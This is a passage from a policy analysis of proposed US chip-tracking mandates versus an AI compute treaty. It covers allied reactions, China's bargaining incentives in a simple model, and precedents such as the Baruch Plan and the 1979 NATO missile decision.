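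Washington is unlikely to let foreign officials examine the work done inside classified sites, or to let foreign governments switch off American chips. It would probably guard that work as closely as it guarded warhead designs under the missile treaties. Negotiators who want an American signature would do better to set the training limit high enough to check compliance with power meters alone, or to keep exempt military sites too small to matter.

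## Whether US allies would accept the same checks

Under the export mandate, allied governments would host chips that report to Washington, or to companies that answer to it, and would have no formal say over the checks. Under a treaty, they would have some influence as parties but would have to open their own computing to the checks. A treaty could hardly work without them, because about 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. If the world total is 20 million H100 equivalents, that share is 3.6 million, enough for 36 training clusters of 100,000 chips each.

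No government in the table below is known to have said publicly whether it would admit treaty inspectors to its own AI data centres. The best evidence is indirect and comes from how these governments have reacted to American export rules and what they have kept out of their own AI agreements.

| Group | Under the export mandate | Under a treaty with equal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of chips and tools: Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | The duty covers AI chips they import, but not factories that only make chips for others | Monitors in factories and inspectors in data centres |
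| Large users with their own regulators: the EU, the United Kingdom | The duty covers new imported chips, and Commerce may record who uses them | Inspectors in commercial data centres and perhaps military ones |
| Hosts of US-built data centres: the Gulf states, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | The same duty, probably with stricter mechanisms where Commerce sees a risk of diversion | Inspectors in data centres that often serve foreign companies |

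### Makers of chips and tools

The Match Act, a separate bill, would make allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. The Senate's defence bill included it in November, as The Korea Times reported, and it is presumably one of the two other China bills that Senator Tim Scott accepted on 3 December. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, Washington would have 150 days to negotiate comparable restrictions with its allies and could extend the talks by up to 90 days. If the talks failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American restrictions on certain foreign-made machines, including on repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories. If the president signed the bill in late December, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027.

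The Dutch government has fought the bill harder than any other. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which dominates the market for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, and its finance chief says a full ban on servicing machines there could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch foreign ministry also objects on principle. A spokesperson told Politico that "each country is responsible for its own national security policy", and so for its own export controls, and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) reproduces the statement.

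A treaty would be compatible with that principle, because the Dutch parliament would have to approve it. The Netherlands already restricts ASML's exports to China under Dutch law, so it mainly objects to Washington making the decision. But a Dutch minister could cite the same principle to keep inspectors out of Dutch military sites. ASML might lose more from a treaty than from the Match Act, since a treaty that limited chip production would reduce its sales everywhere.

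The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has accused Washington of a double standard for asking allies to sell China less while still allowing some advanced AI chips to go there. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites the Dutch news agency ANP. His complaint about reciprocity concerns what Americans may sell, not whether chips inside the United States are checked.

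South Korea's interests are more divided. Samsung and SK hynix both run memory-chip factories in China that the Match Act could make harder to upgrade. The act would also slow their Chinese competitors CXMT and YMTC, which could help the Korean companies keep their market position, according to the industry analysis *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026). South Korea will also have a lot of computing to open to checks. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and several Korean companies.

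The export mandate exempts Taiwan's TSMC as long as it only makes chips that others design, while a treaty that tracked each chip from the factory would subject TSMC to closer monitoring than any other company. Taiwan has sided with Washington on exports, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own export blacklist. It would probably be less willing to admit Chinese inspectors to TSMC's factories, though it might accept inspectors from an international body, as it does at its nuclear plants. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have no known positions on the Chip Security Act.

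### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips without limits. Most other countries faced caps, and those under US arms embargoes were largely shut out. SITA's *Šefčovič* lists the ten EU members in the top tier. The other 17 faced caps despite belonging to the same single market.

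Two EU commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected the day the rule came out. They said that unrestricted sales to the EU were in America's interest and that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, according to Eurocom's *ЕС загрижен от ограничения в износа на американски AI чипове* (2025). They were asking for chips rather than a say in how they are checked. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the tiers in November 2026. The Chip Security Act could bring back a milder version of the tiers, because it would let Commerce require different mechanisms in different regions. Poland, which was under the caps, might then face stricter checks than Germany.

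Europeans also worry about how much of their computing American companies control. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the US government without French approval. A location check reveals much less than a customer's files, but Commerce's record would list each chip's current user, and American companies could run much of the system that supplies its data.

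Huizenga's June text makes some allowance for this. In its proposed rules, due 270 days after enactment, Commerce must explain how they would apply in countries with laws on data privacy or data localisation (keeping certain data inside the country). The rules must also offer "flexibility" where those laws call for a different approach. This doesn't exempt those countries, and Commerce would decide how far to accommodate their laws. If the bill becomes law in late December 2026, European governments would see the proposal in about September 2027 and could comment on it.

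EU law gives a treaty an advantage over the export mandate. Under the EU's data-protection regulation, a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data generally has no force unless an international agreement backs it. The EU's Data Act applies a similar rule to other data that cloud companies hold in the EU. A treaty would provide such an agreement, while the export mandate, as an American law, does not. A treaty would also have more need of that backing than the mandate, because its inspectors would want to know what the chips had been doing as well as where they were.

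In his most recent statements, on 30 November, Šefčovič also said that allies should discuss and agree export controls and avoid any sense of imposition, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026). He spoke after EU trade ministers had raised the Match Act with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US* reports that France and Ireland supported the Dutch, although the French minister said the EU would not rush to take a position while the bill was still before Congress. Greer agreed to keep talking but pointed out that the bill had come from Congress.

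The EU already imposes the kind of duty a treaty would need on its own commercial AI companies. Its AI Act requires any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to notify the Commission if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, wherever the developer is based. However, the Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the EU, Britain and the United States have signed, leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. European governments therefore exempt much the same uses of AI as Washington does.

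France shows how awkward military checks could be. In 2024 its defence ministry chose the American company HPE and the French company Orange to build a classified AI supercomputer with no internet connection. If France ordered new American chips for it after the mandate took effect, a landmark server could not reach them, so Commerce would have to rely on an audit or a signed statement. A treaty might also ask France to admit a Chinese inspector. The European Commission could not agree to that on France's behalf, because EU law leaves national security to each member state.

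The limit on training would also affect Europe. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, so that Europeans could train their own large models. Like the hypothetical Pentagon site, each could reach the MIRI draft's limit within hours. Governments that had just paid for such sites would presumably resist such a low limit, even if the inspections were fair.

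Britain has no known position on the Chip Security Act or on treaty inspections. It quickly matched Washington's nuclear offer in 1967 and might match a US offer again.

### Hosts of US-built data centres

The countries with the least influence over American chip rules have been the most willing to accept checks. The November 2026 rule that removed the old tiers also created a new list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. It covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review. Commerce could also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or blacklisting, The Vanguard USA reports.

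The day after the announcement, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government could facilitate American checks on companies there. It had already done so in June 2025, when BIS officials inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*. Wong said that officials "know exactly" how data centres in Singapore deploy their chips, so the country should find a treaty declaration fairly easy to make. But a minister told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*.

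"Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips that leave the country. It has not required data centres to name their users, though people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The Vanguard USA reports that Johari said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Countries would have to declare similar information under a treaty.

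Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would not accept American restrictions that stop Chinese and other foreign companies from investing in chipmaking there for their own markets, according to *Anwar*, a report on the technology site Lowyat.NET. A treaty that included China might suit him better than the export rules, because Malaysia could accept inspections without appearing to side with Washington.

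Both governments also complain that information flows mostly one way. Johari wants Washington to tell Malaysia which companies are importing the chips, so that his officials can monitor them. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that American agencies did little to help its own investigation despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The same report says the November rule would create a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for American cloud companies. A treaty could address both complaints by giving each host country access to the register of chips in its territory and by holding Amazon to the same rules as local companies. Congress could do much the same in the Chip Security Act without a treaty.

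Thailand is a formal US ally and on the new list, but its position on the checks is unclear. The Gulf states have accepted oversight in exchange for chips since before the mandate. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Neither the Emirati nor the Saudi government has a known position on treaty inspections.

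### Binding Washington or protecting their own sites

Allies' complaints only partly support the idea that they would welcome a treaty because it would bind the United States too. They object to caps, lost sales and decisions made in Washington, but none of the officials quoted here asked the United States to check its own chips. They want a say in decisions more than they want equal obligations, and a treaty would not necessarily give them one. The MIRI draft, for instance, would leave the most important decisions to Washington and Beijing, and an EU government that dislikes taking orders from Congress is unlikely to prefer that arrangement.

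Allies might instead resist because a treaty would reach their own military and commercial sites. They very likely would resist checks on military sites, since the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both exclude defence. Resistance to checks on commercial sites is much less likely. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have all opened their civilian nuclear industries to international inspectors for decades, on stricter terms than the United States accepts. Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, also inspects civilian nuclear material in France, which has nuclear weapons, but does not inspect defence material there. Most allies would probably accept a similar division for AI, provided they helped to run the checks and the training limit still allowed them to make use of their new data centres.

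Military exclusions in allied countries would be less dangerous than an American one, because the chips would be split among many governments. If every country outside the United States and China excluded 5% of its computing, the total would be about 180,000 H100 equivalents, and few governments would hold enough to break a generous training limit alone. But China might add the chips of America's closest allies to the 720,000 H100 equivalents that a 5% exclusion would exempt in the United States, and ask for a larger exclusion of its own.

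## How one-sided deployment changes a rival's willingness to negotiate

A treaty limiting AI would achieve little without China, which can refuse to sign. An export-only mandate could make Beijing more or less willing to accept checks, depending on how much it hurts China and how much suspicion it creates. Past arms control offers some evidence of which effect is usually stronger. The US-China talks of 2026 are weaker evidence, mainly because the mandate is not yet law.

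### Pressure, proof and distrust

A mandate might help most simply by putting pressure on Beijing. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling has supplied about a third of China's AI computing power. If tracking cut off that supply, Beijing would be worse off without a treaty than it is now, and might accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

Deploying the checks could also help by showing that they work. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes discussions among experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The experts valued location checks as a way to decide which chips to investigate first, and several thought chipmakers could quickly make the checks more precise with modest investment. But a Chinese official would also want to know whether the software does anything besides report a location. Years of American use would help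 answer that only if Chinese engineers could examine the code and the records.

The same years of use could deepen distrust. Beijing treated tracking as a threat even before any check was compulsory, when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. If someone found a serious flaw in the deployed firmware, or evidence that American intelligence had exploited it, Chinese officials would have a much better reason to refuse.

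China could also respond by relying more on its own chips. Tang and Tran argue that each added layer of monitoring gives a country more counterintelligence worries and more reason to use domestic computing. Controls can therefore shorten the period in which Washington has leverage. And if the controls work well, Washington may lose interest in a treaty, because it would already be holding China back without limiting its own companies.

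### When Beijing would accept

A small model shows how these effects trade off. Suppose Washington offers Beijing a treaty, and let

- *V* be what the treaty is worth to Beijing, mainly because it restrains American developers;
- *c* be the cost to Beijing of complying and admitting inspectors;
- *L* be Beijing's loss if the checks turn out to be a backdoor or Washington misuses them in some other way;
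- *p* be the probability that Beijing gives to that loss;
- *o* be what Beijing expects to get without a treaty.

Beijing accepts if

*V* − *c* − *pL* > *o*.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Let *V* = 10, *c* = 2 and *L* = 12. If Beijing puts the chance of misuse at 10%, the treaty is worth 10 − 2 − (0.1 × 12) = 6.8 to it.

| Situation | *p* | *o* | Worth of the treaty to Beijing | Beijing's answer |
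|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little distrust, no pressure | 0.1 | 5 | 6.8 | Accept |
| More distrust | 0.3 | 5 | 4.4 | Refuse |
| More distrust and pressure | 0.3 | 4 | 4.4 | Accept |
| The same, after Chinese chips improve | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | Refuse |

Beijing accepts the deal in both the first and third rows, but the mandate cuts its margin from 1.8 to 0.4. Distrust lowers the margin by 2.4, and pressure raises it by only 1. A modest improvement in Chinese chips would then be enough to make Beijing refuse. In general, pressure outweighs distrust only if it lowers *o* by more than *L* times the rise in *p*.

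Washington could also reduce *L*, perhaps more easily than it could persuade Beijing to trust American firmware. Counting chips, for example, could do much less damage than adding firmware to them. If *L* were 2 instead of 12, the treaty would be worth 7.4 to Beijing even at *p* = 0.3. But Beijing would learn less from a count about what American developers were training, so *V* would fall too.

The model treats China as one decision-maker, which overstates how unified the Chinese government is. The Ministry of State Security would presumably estimate a higher *p* than the commerce ministry would, and nobody outside the government knows whose estimate would prevail.

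### Washington's own condition

A treaty also has to be worth signing for the controlling state. Let *W* be what Washington gains from Chinese restraint, *k* what it gives up by accepting limits and inspections itself, and *q* what it expects without a treaty. Washington accepts if

*W* − *k* > *q*.

Suppose *W* = 9 and *k* = 3, so the treaty is worth 6 to Washington. Before the pressure begins, *q* = 5, so Washington would sign, but a distrustful Beijing (*p* = 0.3, *o* = 5) would not. If pressure then cuts Beijing's *o* to 4 and raises Washington's *q* to 6.5, Beijing would sign but Washington no longer would.

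The pressure has also removed a possible bargain. At first Washington had 1 to spare and Beijing was 0.6 short. A concession worth 0.8, such as some chip sales, would have satisfied both, assuming Washington lost as much from it as Beijing gained. Afterwards Beijing has 0.4 to spare but Washington is 0.5 short, so no such concession can satisfy both. Pressure makes a bargain easier only when it hurts the rival more than it helps the controlling state. In a pure race, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two effects cancel out and pressure only changes who has to make the concession.

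President Trump seems to think the AI contest is close to a pure race. On 20 November he said that "whoever wins SI wins" ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI), according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage AI's risks with Beijing while keeping its technological advantage. If Cui is right, Washington would sign only a treaty that preserved most of the American lead, and Beijing would get less from it.

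### Costly signals and going first

Beijing's assessment of the treaty also depends on whether it expects Washington to comply. A promise is poor evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same one. In a 1997 article on signalling in foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can be more convincing. It can *sink costs* by spending money at the start, for example to mobilise troops. It can also *tie its hands* by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public commitment and may lose voters by abandoning it.

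Fearon mostly asked whether rivals would believe a state's resolve to fight, but his reasoning also applies to restraint. A signal is informative if sending it would harm a cheating government more than an honest one. Suppose being believed is worth 3 units to Washington. If it were honest, it would lose 1 unit by opening its data centres to Chinese inspectors, through disruption and lost secrets. If it had a hidden training project, it would lose 5, because the inspectors might find it. Only an honest Washington would open the data centres, so doing so would give Beijing evidence that there was no hidden project.

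The United States would have much the same reasons to track chips in Malaysia whether it meant to keep an AI treaty or break it, so a rival cannot tell from the export mandate which it intends.

Binding itself first could therefore help Washington in two ways. Running the tracking firmware on American servers would lower *p* a little, although it would not rule out a special version for China. Opening American sites would raise *V*, because Beijing would be more confident that the treaty's limits applied to Americans. Some of the self-imposed steps discussed earlier are weak by this standard. A pilot at one site would barely hinder a cheat, who could train somewhere else. A domestic register set up by executive order may not last, because a later president can revoke the order, as Trump did with Biden's.

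Beijing might take what Washington offers and give nothing back, because each American site opened without a treaty provides some of the reassurance that Beijing would otherwise have to make concessions to get. Washington could limit that risk by making the first step small or easy to reverse, but the step would then be less convincing. No design removes this trade-off completely, but a reasonable compromise is to open a few large sites for a fixed period and extend the period only if Beijing opens similar sites.

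### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs on 14 June 1946, when its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country, and its inspectors would have wide access. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system of control was working.

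This order favoured Washington. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors to its territory and wait for other countries to agree that the system was good enough, all while the Americans still had their bombs. Even after the bombs were gone, American scientists would have known how to make more. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: states would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months. The commission approved the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

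In the model's terms, putting American disarmament last lowered the treaty's value to Moscow. A plan that put American-designed checks on Chinese chips now, but left American chips unchecked until a later Congress agreed, would lower a treaty's value to Beijing in the same way.

But the order of steps may not have decided the outcome. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so without a treaty he could expect to have one within a few years. He may well have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet territory. China is also in a stronger position than Stalin was. The United States leads in AI but has no monopoly, since China already has advanced AI developers and makes some of its own chips.

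### NATO's missiles in 1979

The best example of successful pressure began on 12 December 1979, when NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and, in the same decision, offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of western Europe. The American missiles included 108 Pershing IIs, which could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

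The talks opened in November 1981 and made no progress for two years. When the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and led to the INF Treaty, which banned both sides' missiles.

Deployment gave Moscow a strong reason to bargain, and many of NATO's supporters credit it with the treaty. But the walkout shows that pressure can set talks back for more than a year before they improve. It is also hard to say how much credit the missiles deserve, since Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and was more willing than his predecessors to admit inspectors. A different Soviet leader might have kept refusing despite the missiles.

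NATO's 1979 decision offered a trade under which Moscow could get rid of the Pershing IIs by giving up the SS-20s. Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act offers Beijing no such trade. Beijing would probably not concede much to end tracking in Malaysia anyway. It wants access to better chips, so Washington would have to bargain with the export ban, and tracking mostly makes the ban harder to evade. An AI version of the 1979 decision would announce the tighter enforcement together with the terms on which Washington would relax it.

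### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and destroy them, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to respond but did not make the cuts conditional on an answer. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty.

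This precedent appeals to supporters of self-application, but it was an unusually easy case. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, and the United States had little use left for nuclear artillery in Germany, so giving it up was a fairly weak signal by Fearon's standard. Bush also worried about who would control Soviet warheads after the failed coup in August, and Gorbachev had his own reasons to bring them home. Each side was responding to a shared danger at least as much as to the other's cuts.

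The cuts also had no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of its promises, which they had no agreed way to check. Beijing might match an American decision to publish chip totals, but neither government would rely on the other's unverified figure for its security. AI chips are also among the things both governments most want to keep, unlike short-range warheads in 1991.

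### H200 sales and Chinese chips

In 2026 Washington loosened one important chip control, and the result was surprising. In January it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for H200 sales to China. According to Tang and Tran, licences came with several conditions:

- total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users;
- sellers had to identify who would use the chips, including remotely, and restrict resale;
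- the chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States.

Tang and Tran cite estimates that an H200 is about six times as powerful as an H20 and that the cap allowed more than twice as many H200s as the comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

Tang and Tran report that Beijing approved imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. A government desperate for computing power would have bought as many chips as it could. By 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200. He said China was trying to build its own chip industry but was probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

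Distrust may have contributed to Beijing's discouragement of purchases, but the tracking software itself is an unlikely cause. When Trump first said he would allow the sales, TRT World reported that analysts doubted Beijing would let companies buy the chips while Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about location tracking. But Nvidia made the software optional for customers, and in February it appeared to work only on newer Blackwell chips, according to Tang and Tran. Beijing was therefore discouraging a chip that did not have the feature. It may have feared some other backdoor, disliked the requirement to name users, or wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

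China still has some interest in American chips. Looser chip controls were among President Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That request is consistent with the weak H200 orders if Beijing wants better chips, or fewer conditions, while limiting Chinese companies' dependence on them. Washington would then still have something to trade, though less than supporters of strict controls tend to assume.

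As Huawei's shipments grow, China's alternative to a deal gradually improves. Trump accepted the general point in November, saying, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Chatham House cites an earlier example, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone that appeared in 2023 despite American export controls on 5G technology.

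The H200 episode suggests that tracking plays a small part in China's shift to its own chips. Beijing steered companies towards Chinese chips even after Washington relaxed its rules, so it would probably have done the same with or without a mandate. Those who object that a mandate would drive China to build its own chips are right that China is moving that way, but they probably overestimate how much the mandate would add.

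### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Washington and Beijing began talks on AI the same year. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the talks one of the main results of Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May, although at first only China announced them. It warns that worries about access, verification and relative advantage could easily disrupt them.

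Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, and China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Roytburg reports that Bessent proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. A few days later the governments published nearly identical commitments, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both said they would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and create a communication channel for incidents. The main difference was that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

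The channel is modest, and its details were still vague in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In the model, that belief raises *o*, whether or not it is correct.

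Before the next meeting, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives much the same list. Neither report mentions inspections, chip counts or any other form of verification.

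Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry had said it was strongly dissatisfied and had threatened countermeasures. Chips did not appear in China's published account of the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Xi did call for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

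Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements included this understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

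There is no public evidence that the two governments discussed verifying limits on AI computing in 2026. They may have done so privately, but every commitment they announced can work without one side inspecting the other. An incident channel carries very little risk of a backdoor, so *L* is close to zero. Beijing's agreement to one is therefore almost no evidence of whether it would accept inspectors or American-designed firmware in its data centres.

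People outside the two governments have gone further. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked Washington to support work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (Amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*). Roytburg reports that in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that governments should build systems to verify each other's commitments. In late November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and says that finding acceptable arrangements will require more research and testing. The Chinese scholars' involvement suggests the topic is open for discussion in China, though it doesn't show that officials would agree to anything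 in the paper.

China has already described the principles it would probably invoke if verification reaches the agenda. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in September that reciprocity means neither country stands above the other and each side's concerns get equal treatment. He said fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Both definitions appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*. A Chinese negotiator could cite reciprocity to oppose checks that exempt American chips, and fairness to oppose any treaty that preserves the American lead.

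### Why 2026 cannot settle the question

The Shenzhen summit is evidence against the strongest objection to one-sided controls, which is that any American control will stop China from talking about AI. China hosted a friendly summit three days after a new chip restriction that it considered coercive. The summit is not evidence of much more, because cancelling it would have been damaging for Xi, and agreeing to keep talking is much easier than agreeing to inspections.

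The mandate had not begun, so Beijing could react to the bill's progress through Congress but not to years of experience with the checks. Many other things also changed during the year. The two governments agreed on a framework for $30 billion in tariff cuts and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The attack on Hugging Face may also have made both governments take AI accidents more seriously, which would raise *V* independently of chip controls.

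The prospect of talks can also affect chip controls. Trump reportedly postponed tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters, according to Head Topics. If Washington softens its controls whenever it expects useful talks, friendly talks will tend to follow soft controls even if the controls have no effect on Beijing.

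Better evidence would come from varying the required mechanism while keeping the chip the same. Under Huizenga's June text, Commerce could require different mechanisms from different users. For example, it could let some Chinese buyers of licensed H200s comply through an audit and make others install location firmware. If Beijing approved purchases only for the audit group, it would probably be because it distrusted the firmware. If it approved few purchases for either group, a better explanation would be that it was protecting Chinese chipmakers. Commerce is unlikely to run such an experiment on purpose, but a change in its rules could produce something similar.

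The legal timetable could also help show whether the mandate harmed negotiations, because Congress would have set the dates for the proposed rules and the start of the duty without regard to any summit. If Chinese officials had been discussing verification and stopped just after one of those dates, citing the chip checks, that would be fairly strong evidence of harm. Another general complaint about export controls would be much weaker evidence, because Beijing objects to nearly all of them.

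To find out whether pressure works, Washington would have to make Beijing the same offer before and after tightening enforcement and compare the answers. It could distinguish distrust from lack of interest by offering two versions of a small pilot, one with American-run checks in China and one that uses jointly controlled equipment and starts at a site in the United States. If Beijing accepted only the second, Washington would know that control of the checks or the order of steps mattered. If Beijing refused both, it more likely expected to do better without a deal.
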